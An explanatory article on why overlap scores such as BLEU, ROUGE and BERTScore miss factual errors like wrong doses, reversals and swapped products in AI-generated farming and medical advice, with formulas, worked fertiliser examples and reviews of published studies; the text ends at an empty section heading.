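# Why BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore miss factual errors in generated advice

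## How generated advice is scored against an expert's answer

Farmers, patients and pharmacists can now get advice from computer systems, most of which use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more. Developers often judge this advice by comparing it with an expert's answer to the same question. A second program scores how closely the two texts resemble each other. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore (overlap scores, for short). BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the texts share, while BERTScore compares words using lists of numbers that represent their use in context. All three measure resemblance, so a developer who uses them to measure correctness is assuming that advice closer to the expert's answer is more likely to be correct.

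In an invented example, a farmer asks how much urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to put on knee-high maize. An agronomist answers: "Apply 50 kg of urea per acre when the soil is moist, and do not let the granules touch the leaves." The system gives the same answer with 500 in place of 50. Twenty of the 21 words match, in the same order, but a farmer who follows the system's answer pays for ten times the fertiliser and may well lose the crop.

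### From a list of questions to a score

Developers start with a list of questions and a reference answer to each, which an expert has written or approved. In *FHIR-RAG-MEDS*, Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to write roughly 70 questions and answers on dementia, chronic lung disease, high blood pressure and age-related muscle loss. In *AgriRegion*, Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) assembled 160 farming questions across 12 subject areas, from soil to aquaculture. Their reference answers are terse, such as this one on soil acidity for field corn: "Target pH 6.0–6.5; apply lime if buffer pH indicates need." *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) presents "golden" question-and-answer sets developed from five advisory services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

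A language model drafts some reference answers, which experts then review. For *Agri-MRAG*, Liu, Lei and Zhang (2026) had a language model describe photographs of diseased fruit crops and then write two question-and-answer pairs for each one. Five specialists in plant disease, insects and crop protection reviewed every pair, using criteria that included factual correctness and the safety of any treatment. They accepted 72% of the pairs as drafted, corrected 20% and rejected 8%. This review is more thorough than most, but the language model still chose the wording of most of the references. A system with similar phrasing may therefore score higher even if its advice is no more accurate.

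Once the references are ready, the system under test answers every question, and the scoring program prepares each answer and its reference for comparison. Fanuel and colleagues convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation and remove stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") before they compute BLEU and ROUGE. These routine steps can change the meaning of advice, because many standard stopword lists include "not", and a program that simply deletes punctuation turns 2.5 into 25. The program then compares each answer with its reference, and the developer reports an average over the whole set.

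### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU is the oldest of them. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it for machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional's. The unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words: "urea" is a unigram, "of urea" a bigram. BLEU rests on precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with one safeguard. A "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times would otherwise get full marks against "The cat is on the mat", because every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The share drops from 7/7 to 2/7. For n-grams of length *n* the clipped precision is

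$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{A}\sum_{g}\min\big(C_A(g),\,C_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{A}\sum_{g} C_A(g)}$$

Here *A* runs over all the generated answers in the test set and *g* over the distinct n-grams in each answer. *C<sub>A</sub>(g)* is the number of times *g* occurs in the answer, and *C<sub>R</sub>(g)* is the number of times it occurs in the reference. If a question has several references, *C<sub>R</sub>(g)* is the highest count in any single reference.

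Precision alone would favour very short texts. The two words "of the" would score perfectly against almost any English paragraph. So BLEU combines the precisions and then multiplies by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

*N* is the longest n-gram length, normally 4, and *w<sub>n</sub>* is the weight on each length, normally 1/4. *BP* is the brevity penalty, *c* is the total length of the generated text, and *r* is the total length of the references. An 80-word text scored against a 100-word reference loses about 22% of its score. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. Papineni and colleagues chose it because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer,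 so single-word precision would dominate a plain average.

A geometric mean is zero whenever any of its terms is zero. This hardly ever happens when BLEU pools its counts over a test set of hundreds of sentences, as it was originally designed to do. But it happens with a single short answer whenever the answer shares no run of four words with the reference, so programs that compute BLEU on single answers add a correction called smoothing. *PlantVLM-Edge* (Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) pools the counts for BLEU and averages its other scores question by question. Liu and colleagues instead take the arithmetic mean of BLEU at lengths one to four, so the two papers use the name BLEU for different quantities.

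A BLEU score depends partly on the number of reference texts, so it can't be read as the percentage of an answer that is correct. In the original experiments, the same human translation scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two. The advice tests described above generally have only one reference answer per question.

ROUGE followed in 2004, when Lin, in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summarisation. A summary ought to contain what the human summary contains, so Lin put the reference's n-grams in the denominator and measured recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the generated text. Papers now commonly report F1, which combines recall with precision:

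$$R_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(C_A(g),C_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}C_R(g)}, \qquad P_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(C_A(g),C_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}C_A(g)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

*R<sub>n</sub>* is recall and *P<sub>n</sub>* is precision. The counts are defined as they were for BLEU, but for a single answer and its reference. *F<sub>1</sub>* is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. The result is ROUGE-1 when *n* = 1 and ROUGE-2 when *n* = 2.

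ROUGE-L drops the fixed length. It looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words stand in between:

$$R_L = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P_L = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{k}, \qquad F_L = \frac{2P_LR_L}{P_L+R_L}$$

*X* is the reference, *m* words long, and *Y* is the generated answer, *k* words long. *LCS(X,Y)* is the number of words in their longest common subsequence, and *R<sub>L</sub>*, *P<sub>L</sub>* and *F<sub>L</sub>* are the recall, precision and F1 calculated from it. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words and one of its three bigrams, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same scores. ROUGE-L correctly ranks the first above the second, at 0.75 against 0.5, but the second still gets half the maximum score even though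 it swaps the killer and the victim.

BERTScore was an answer to a different complaint, that word matching punishes paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that, with "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". They meant their score for generated text in general and tested it on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. A language model such as BERT first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on its neighbours. The program then pairs each word with whichever word in the other text has the most similar vector:

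$$R_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1 \le j \le k}\cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P_B = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{1 \le i \le m}\cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F_B = \frac{2P_BR_B}{P_B+R_B}$$

As in ROUGE-L, the reference is *m* words long and the generated answer *k*. The vector of the reference's *i*-th word is *u<sub>i</sub>*, and that of the answer's *j*-th word is *v<sub>j</sub>*. *cos(u<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>)* is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, and *max* is the highest similarity. *R<sub>B</sub>*, *P<sub>B</sub>* and *F<sub>B</sub>* are again recall, precision and F1. The matching is greedy, meaning each word is matched to the most similar word in the other text, even if that word has already been matched. An optional setting gives rare words more weight.

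Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a baseline *b*, the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences, and dividing by 1 − *b*. If *b* were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but readers can't tell how far above chance an unexplained "BERTScore 0.90" is.

Developers adopted these scores because human evaluation was slow. Papineni and colleagues describe human evaluations of translation that took weeks or months, while developers wanted to know the effect of each day's changes. Lin estimated that the manual work for one summarisation contest took more than 3,000 hours. An overlap score costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time under the same settings, and needs no expert once the references exist. In *Agri-MRAG*, Liu and colleagues compared eleven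 settings of their system on two test sets with 6,990 questions in total, which comes to nearly 77,000 answers, too many for a panel of agronomists to read.

### What can be wrong with an answer

Some errors in advice matter much more than others to the person who follows it. The 500 kg of urea is a wrong critical detail, meaning a detail that can make the advice harmful if it is changed. Products, frequencies and timings are also critical details. An omission leaves out something the farmer needed, such as the warning about granules on the leaves. A reversal keeps the subject but gives the opposite instruction, such as "let the granules touch the leaves". An unsupported addition makes a claim that has no basis, such as a recommendation to mix the urea with a particular insecticide.

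*AgroTools* (2026), a test of farming assistants that can call on other software, makes similar distinctions in its marking instructions. The grader must check for missing core content, contradiction, reversal and invented facts. A paraphrase counts as correct. Extra detail is not penalised if it is true and does not conflict with the reference. Unsupported detail gets no credit, and it lowers the mark if it materially conflicts with the reference. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) describes a separate check for dangerous conflicts with facts that experts have verified.

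In overlap scores, missing words lower recall and additional words lower precision, whether the words carried a warning or a pleasantry. A true and useful sentence that the expert did not think to include lowers BLEU or ROUGE precision as much as a false one of the same length, if neither shares n-grams with the reference.

Medical researchers often sort errors by subject instead. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) uses clinical texts whose errors concern diagnosis, the organism behind an infection, management, treatment or drug therapy. In one text, "aortic stenosis" replaces "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. This is a diagnostic error by subject, but its form is a wrong critical detail, as in the urea example. The form determines how much the error changes an overlap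 score.

### Agreement with people, answer by answer or system by system

The usual argument for an overlap score is that it correlates with human judgement. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, around 0 when one set doesn't help predict the other, and −1 when one set always falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's measure only how well the two sets agree on the order of the items.

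The meaning of a correlation coefficient depends on whether individual answers or whole systems are being ranked. Answer-level agreement measures whether the score is higher for answers that experts consider better. System-level agreement measures whether the system that experts prefer overall also has the higher mean score. System-level agreement can be excellent while answer-level agreement is poor. Suppose system A gives the right dose 90 times in 100, system B does so 60 times in 100, and A also words its answers more like the experts. A will correctly have the higher mean score, but its ten wrong doses may still score as high as its ninety right ones. The system ranking therefore doesn't help a service that wants to hold back bad answers before a farmer reads them.

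Papineni and colleagues explain in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test set, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from it. Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia". The system loses marks for a good phrase, but its competitors lose marks on other phrases, and these losses even out over many sentences. This reasoning holds for word choice but not for rare, serious mistakes, which averaging makes harder to see.

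The early claims about BLEU and ROUGE were also later applied more broadly than their evidence covered. BLEU's correlation of 0.99 with human judges came from comparing three machine translation systems and two human translators. The judges read only English and rated readability and fluency, so they had no reason to mark down a wrong number. With judges who also knew Chinese, the source language, the correlation was 0.96. Lin compared each summarisation system's average ROUGE score with its average human score and found correlations as high as 0.99 on one year's single-document summaries, but ROUGE-L's correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.65 on 100-word summaries of several documents. The human scores also measured overlap, because they recorded how much of a human-written summary's content the machine's summary covered.

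Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore at both levels. At system level, the correlation coefficient for its F1 was 0.999 for German-to-English translation, with 16 systems, and 0.499 for Turkish-to-English, with five. With only a few systems to rank, misplacing one can change the coefficient a great deal.

### Scoring practice in 2025 and 2026

Overlap scores are still routinely used to evaluate advice, sometimes as the main evidence that a system is reliable. *AgriRegion* looks up passages from farming publications, preferring local ones, before it answers. In its developers' comparison, it scored 0.65 on BLEU-4 (n-grams up to length four), 0.72 on ROUGE-L and 0.90 on BERTScore. GPT-4-Turbo, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answered without looking anything up, scored 0.55, 0.61 and 0.82. Fanuel and colleagues' abstract reports a 10–20% reduction in hallucinations (invented or unfounded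 statements), but the matching figure in their results is a 10–20% gain in overlap scores and two other measures of agreement with the reference wording. The conclusion mentions high human ratings for truthfulness, but the results contain no such ratings.

The six printed examples cast doubt on the inference. Four of the reference answers contain a number: a soil pH, a threshold for treating soybeans, and storage temperatures for cucumbers and leafy greens. GPT-4-Turbo gave the right number in all four. Six examples prove little about 160 questions, but they show that an answer can lose marks for lacking local detail even when it contains no invented facts.

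Kabak and colleagues rejected BLEU because it penalizes harmless differences in medical phrasing. They used ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, a word-matching score that also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. They warn that none of these measures factual correctness, since a wrong answer can score high and a right one can score low if its wording differs from the reference. Three physicians also rated the answers from 1 to 5. The system's answers on dementia and chronic lung disease had almost the same ROUGE-L (0.254 and 0.259) and BERTScore (0.637 and 0.631), but the physicians' average ratings were 3.67 and 4.38. ROUGE-L was much higher for muscle loss, at 0.465, but the physicians' average was 4.36, about the same as for lung disease.

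Four averages from one system are weak evidence, but they seem inconsistent with the study's reported correlation of 0.85 between "automated scores" and physicians' marks. Kabak and colleagues do not specify which score or level that figure refers to. It may mostly reflect the language model they also used as a grader, whose averages equal the physicians' to two decimals on three of the four conditions.

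Other studies apply the same metrics to questions where the advice depends on a single detail. Wagle and colleagues' test material includes 3,234 questions on how to control insect pests and 345 on when to control them. Ahmed and colleagues grade corrected medical sentences by combining ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT (a similarity score from a trained model).

*Agri-MRAG* (2026) reports BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR but acknowledges that these scores mainly measure textual consistency with the reference answers "rather than diagnostic correctness itself". It leaves expert evaluation to future work. Elsewhere, though, it treats higher scores as a sign of more accurate diagnoses, and it uses the scores to choose how many passages the system retrieves and when it consults them. One of the paper's examples suggests why that is risky. Shown a photograph of a squash leaf with powdery mildew, several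 of the competing models answered "downy mildew", a different disease that calls for different treatment but shares the word "mildew" with the correct answer.

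## What the formulas do with one wrong word

With a short instruction, a reader can count every n-gram by hand. Suppose a rice grower asks about fertiliser, and the agronomist's reference answer is "Apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting the rice", which is 13 words long. Four invented systems answer the same question. The first copies the reference but writes 600 for 60. The second recommends potash, a potassium fertiliser that supplies no nitrogen, instead of urea. The third puts "Do not" in front of an otherwise perfect copy. The fourth gives the right advice in different words: "Three weeks after you transplant, top-dress the field with urea at 60 kg/ha." (To top-dress is to spread fertiliser over a crop that is already growing.)

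The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation, treat "top-dress" and "kg/ha" as two words each, and use neither smoothing nor stemming (reducing words to their stems). The ROUGE figures are F1 scores.

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kg instead of 60 kg | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Potash instead of urea | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| "Do not apply" instead of "Apply" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
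| Correct advice, reworded | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0 |

The answer that tells the farmer not to fertilise at all scores highest on all three measures, while the only answer the farmer should follow scores lowest by a wide margin.

### Where the numbers come from

BLEU-4 uses four counts for each answer, one for each n-gram length. The table shows how many of each answer's n-grams also occur in the reference, out of the total.

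| N-gram length | 600 for 60 | Potash for urea | "Do not apply" | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| 2 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 3 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Writing 600 for 60 spoils one single word and two bigrams, "apply 600" and "600 kg". It also spoils two runs of three words and two of four. The answer is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and

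$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{12}{13}\cdot\frac{10}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{8}{10}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{72}{143}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.84$$

The potash answer also has one wrong word, but its BLEU score drops further, to 0.76, because of the word's position. "Potash" is in the middle of the sentence, so it is part of four four-word runs, while the second word is part of only two. If the wrong word came at the end ("maize" for "rice"), it would spoil just one run of each length and BLEU would be 0.91.

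The "Do not apply" answer contains the whole reference, so its ROUGE recall is perfect. The two extra words lower only precision, to 13/15. If the scoring program first deletes stopwords, including "do" and "not", the answer becomes identical to the reference and gets a perfect score on every measure.

The reworded answer shares five words with the reference: "after", "the", "urea", "60" and "kg". It puts the date before the dose, while the reference puts the dose first, so at most two of the five occur in the same order, which is why ROUGE-L is so low. BLEU is zero because no run of three words matches. Stemming would match "transplant" with "transplanting" and raise ROUGE-1 to 0.43. A common form of smoothing, which adds one to both counts for every length above one, would raise BLEU to about 0.125. Both scores would still be far below those of the answer with the tenfold overdose.

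### Every word has the same weight

Each word of the reference counts for one thirteenth of ROUGE-1 recall, regardless of how changing it would affect the field. Replacing "per" with "a" gives "60 kg of urea a hectare", which is good English and means the same, but it gets the same ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU scores as the potash answer. Spelling out the dose as "sixty" gets the same scores as changing it to 600.

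Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a word that matches nothing in the references adds nothing to the BLEU score, so any other unmatched word can replace it without changing the score. In their example, "black" and "helicopters" could replace the unmatched words in the system's output. By the same rule, 65 kg, 600 kg and 6,000 kg of urea all get the same score, though 65 kg is a slight excess and 6,000 kg would be a disaster.

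Sometimes a serious error doesn't lower the ROUGE-1 score. "Apply 21 kg of urea per hectare 60 days after transplanting the rice" has both the dose and the date wrong, but it contains exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.00. ROUGE-L and BLEU take some account of word order and fall to 0.85 and 0.62, but both are still far above the scores of the correct rewording.

Because each word has equal weight, common words dominate the score over a whole test set. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) blanked out words in human-written image captions. Removing every "a" cut BLEU from 20.0 to 9.2, while removing every "people" cut it only to 19.5.

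The penalty for rewording also shows up in real output. Callison-Burch and colleagues print two machine translations of a news sentence about an Iranian minister who would boycott a conference. One says that he "will not attend", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The other leaves out the boycott and got 3 and 2. Word matching gives "will not attend" no credit for meaning the same as "would boycott", and the worse translation shares more single words with the references (27 against 24) and more bigrams (20 against 19). The better one is ahead only on four-word runs, by 12 to 10.

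Reference answers to farming or medical questions can be reworded just as freely, and experts can write quite different answers to the same question. In the rice example, a correct answer that changes most of the words loses about two thirds of its ROUGE-1 score, while a wrong answer that changes one word loses a thirteenth.

### Longer answers hide the error

A thirteenth is a large share compared with what the same error would cost in a longer answer. If one word in *n* is wrong and the rest match, ROUGE-1 is (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose the fertiliser instruction is part of a full page of advice nine times as long, 117 words, and everything else agrees with the reference. Writing 600 for 60 now leaves ROUGE-1 at 116/117, or 0.99. BLEU takes off more, because each wrong word spoils several n-grams, but dilution affects it as well. For a wrong word with at least three words on either side,

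$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{(n-5)(n-7)}{n(n-2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

which is 0.76 for 13 words and 0.98 for 117. The farmer still spreads ten times too much urea.

At this length, a polite closing can lower ROUGE-1 more than an overdose does. Adding "I hope this helps you" to a correct 117-word answer lowers the score by about 0.021, to 0.98, if the reference has no such ending. The wrong dose lowers it by less than 0.009.

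Averaging scores across a test further reduces the effect of each error. In a test the size of AgriRegion's, with 160 questions and 13-word answers, about 21 answers would need a wrong dose before mean ROUGE-1 fell by 0.01. With 117-word answers, a wrong dose in every answer would lower the mean by less than 0.01.

### BERTScore and words that fit the same gap

BERTScore gives partial credit for words that differ, which ought to help the correct rewording. It also helps the wrong dose. Suppose that the answer and the reference both have *n* words and differ in one. Let *s* be the cosine similarity between the wrong word's vector and the right word's, and assume that each is the other's best match. If every other word keeps the same vector in both texts, *n* − 1 words have a similarity of 1 and one has a similarity of *s*. Precision and recall are then equal, and

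$$F_B = \frac{(n-1)+s}{n} = 1-\frac{1-s}{n}$$

The error lowers BERTScore by (1 − *s*)/*n*. If *s* were zero, the drop would be 1/*n*, the same as in ROUGE-1. For any *s* above zero, BERTScore drops less than ROUGE-1. With an illustrative *s* of 0.9, the 600 kg answer scores 0.992, and a 117-word answer with the same error scores 0.999. With an illustrative *s* of 0.5, the scores are 0.96 and 0.996.

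The formula is a simplification, because BERT's vectors depend on context. Changing 60 to 600 also shifts the vectors of "kg", "urea" and the other words a little, so the real loss may be larger. Context matters most when words change places. With fixed vectors, the answer that swaps 21 and 60 would score a perfect 1, since each number would still match the same number elsewhere in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 667 sentence pairs made by this kind of swap, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and the reverse. They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.69 and BLEU 0.53. Context helps, but BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher nearly a third of the time.

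The value of *s* depends on how a language model learns its vectors. BERT and similar models learn by filling in missing words. In "Apply ___ kg of urea per hectare", 60 fits the gap, and so do 50 and 600. In "Spray with ___ when the larvae appear", many insecticides fit, including some that are illegal on the crop in question. Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors. This approach relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with related meanings appear in similar contexts. But words with opposite meanings do too. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold".

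*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of a few words in GloVe, an older collection with one fixed vector per word. The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and those of "expensive" were, in order, "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Vectors that depend on context can separate different uses of one word, but they help little with a wrong dose. If one text says 60 and the other 600, the surrounding words are the same, which probably brings the two numbers' vectors closer together.

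Mrkšić and colleagues also tried to fix this problem. They took nearly 13,000 pairs of opposites and 32,000 pairs of synonyms from dictionaries and similar resources, then adjusted the vectors to push the opposites apart and pull the synonyms together. The GloVe vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The method would suit a fixed list of products, since a developer could declare every pair of pesticides to be opposites. It would be harder to apply to doses, because no dictionary lists 60 and 600 as opposites, and whether 65 is close enough to 60 depends on the product.

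*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vectors represent numbers. Each of its 1,000 test items has a question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and two answers that differ only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. A model passes if its vector for the question is closer to the right answer's than to the wrong one's. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the average score was 54%; guessing would score 50%. Newer models built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older ones, and the best result for any model and format was 74%. RoBERTa, the type of model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for scoring English text, scored between 47% and 53% in every format.

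This evidence is only indirect for BERTScore, because Deng and colleagues compared vectors for whole sentences, while BERTScore compares words. Recognizing that 20 is more than 15 is also harder than detecting that 60 and 600 differ. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, provides more direct evidence. It found that BERTScore often gives similar scores to sentences whose figures are as far apart as 2% and 200%.

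Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakness with ordinary machine translations. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations by closeness to the reference, once by human judgement and once by BERTScore. One translation had the wrong day for Hungary closing its border, Tuesday night instead of Monday. The judges ranked it 413th and BERTScore ranked it 135th. Another named English instead of German as the language that job-seekers lacked. The judges ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. A third gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. The judges ranked it 124th and BERTScore ranked it 551st. BERTScore therefore ranked a correct conversion of units far below a wrong day or a wrong language.

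The same thing can happen to the reworded rice answer. With *s* at 0.9, the 600 kg answer has a recall of 0.992. The reworded answer shares five of the reference's 13 words. Even if those five counted as perfect matches, the other eight would need an average similarity of about 0.99 to match that recall. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) reports a much lower average, 0.76, for one-word synonyms that human annotators had given the top rating. That figure comes from the last layer of BERT, and BERTScore normally uses an earlier layer, so its figures would differ. The pairs with low similarity included "79.0" and "seventy-nine".

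The five shared words would not count as perfect matches either, because their contexts differ. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity between BERT vectors understates how similar people consider frequent words in different contexts, even when the two words are the same. A correct paraphrase puts many common words in new contexts, and each of them may lower its score.

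### Giving rare words more weight

If equal weight is the problem, an obvious repair is unequal weight. The usual method is inverse document frequency, or idf, which treats a word as more informative the fewer texts contain it. In the version that Zhang and colleagues offer as an option,

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{M_w}{M}$$

where *M* is the number of reference answers in the test set and *M<sub>w</sub>* is the number that contain the word *w*. Weighted recall is the total weight of the matched words divided by the total weight of all the words in the reference.

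Suppose the rice question belongs to a set of 64 questions about fertiliser. "Of" and "the" occur in all 64 references and get a weight of 0. "Apply", "kg", "urea", "per", "hectare" and "rice" occur in 32 each, which gives each a weight of 1 using base-2 logarithms. "Days" and "after" occur in 16 each and get a weight of 2. "60", "21" and "transplanting" occur in four each and get a weight of 4. The weights add up to 22.

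| Change to the reference | Harmful? | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 for 60 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| "Sixty" for 60 | No | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| "Planting out" for "transplanting" | No | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Potash for urea | Yes | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| "A" for "per" | No | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| "Do not" added | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With weighting, the overdose lowers the score by more than twice as much as before, but so do two harmless changes. The potash error lowers it by less than before, because "urea" is common in a set of questions about fertiliser. Specialised test sets will often have this effect, because their references mention the most important products most often. "Not" is common almost everywhere, so weighting does little to catch a reversal.

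Weighting can plausibly help with a different problem, which is detecting that one system drops important words more often than another. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, applied it to translations of 100 French news texts. In one sentence, two systems matched the same number of words in the human translation, but one matched "heads" and "confrontation" where the other matched "case" and "had". Plain recall was 0.65 for both. With idf-based weights (which also rise when a word is frequent within the text), recall was 0.53 for the first and 0.42 for the second, which fits the intuition that the first kept more of the content. Across the four systems with human ratings, BLEU had a correlation of 0.59 with ratings of how much meaning came through. Weighted recall reached between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on the weights and the reference,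 but plain recall had already reached 0.67 to 0.70, and with only four systems even the weighted result is not statistically significant. Weighting also can't identify which replacements for an important word are dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding idf weights to BERTScore improved its agreement with human ratings of image captions, but in translation the weights sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all. They left the weights out of the rest of their experiments.

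Developers can also give words extra weight by subject instead of rarity. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) doubled the weight of every word that had a medical meaning in a large medical vocabulary. They then measured how well the precision half of BERTScore, with and without the extra weight, correlated with annotators' counts of correct and missing facts in computer-written clinical notes. With the extra weight, the average correlation with the share of the note's facts that were correct rose from 0.34 to 0.41, but the correlation with the share of the reference's facts that the note included fell from 0.17 to 0.09. The correlation with a combined measure, which also took account of invented and omitted facts, fell from 0.28 to 0.26. A wrong number in a dose would probably keep its ordinary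 weight, because "60" by itself is not a medical term, although the drug's name is.

### Rescaling BERTScore

Rescaling enlarges any drop in score that an error causes. The program's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, gives an example where the same texts score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. These scores imply a baseline *b* of about 0.83, so dividing by 1 − *b* makes every difference between two scores nearly six times as large.

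For the 600 kg answer, with the illustrative *s* of 0.9, the score drops from 0.992 to 0.95, which a reader is more likely to notice. But the same stretching applies to correct answers. If the reworded answer had a raw score of 0.95, which is generous, it would now have 0.71, and its distance behind the overdose would grow from 0.04 to 0.25. A developer who rejected answers below a cut-off would have to move the cut-off, and would then reject the same answers as before.

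### Adding reference answers

Adding more references directly reduces the penalty for rewording. If the agronomist adds "Three weeks after you transplant, top-dress the field with urea at 60 kg/ha" as a second reference, the fourth system's answer gets full marks. Another correct wording may need a third reference. If an expert might choose among three wordings at each of five places in a short instruction, that instruction has 243 possible versions.

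Adding a reference can raise a wrong answer's score but not lower it, because Lin takes the highest ROUGE score against any single reference. Zhang and colleagues do the same for BERTScore. With both references, the 600 kg answer still scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1 and 0.84 on BLEU.

BLEU has an extra weakness because it pools n-grams from all the references. Callison-Burch and colleagues warn that an answer can combine pieces of different references that don't belong together, and that the risk grows with every reference added. Suppose the second agronomist prefers to split the dose: "Apply 30 kg of urea per hectare 10 days after transplanting the rice, then repeat at 30 days." Both references recommend 60 kg in total. A system answers: "Apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 10 days after transplanting the rice, then repeat at 30 days." That is 120 kg, twice what either expert advised. But every run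 of up to four words occurs in one reference or the other. "Apply 60 kg of" comes from the first, and "urea per hectare 10" from the second. No four-word run includes both the dose and the date, so the counts don't reflect the conflict. The answer is as long as the second reference, so there is no brevity penalty. BLEU is exactly 1.00, while ROUGE-1, which uses one reference at a time, is 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues mention a variant of BLEU whose references include sentences that human annotators have marked as bad. For the rice question, an agronomist could list the 600 kg answer among them, which would give the program some information about harm. That information would cover only the listed mistakes, and not an answer of 700 kg.

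## Tests that plant an error and score the answer again

When Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore in 2019, they reported in an appendix that it "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". For example, it ranked a translation with the wrong day and another with the wrong language far higher than the human judges did. BLEU ranked the one with the wrong day 55th out of 560 translations, even higher than BERTScore did. Both metrics also overrated a translation that left out "running" when the reference was "His car was still running in the driveway". The judges ranked it 299th, BERTScore 49th and BLEU 71st.

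Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. They also don't isolate the error. The translation with the wrong day begins "Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its 175 km long border", and the judges may have marked it down partly for its word order.

Later researchers planted the errors themselves. They took a good text, changed one thing, and scored both versions against the same reference, so any drop in the score must have come from that change. Deciding how large the drop should be is harder, and the studies below differ mainly in how they do it. These tests can't measure how often real systems make such errors, because the researchers choose how many to plant.

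### Human ratings as the yardstick

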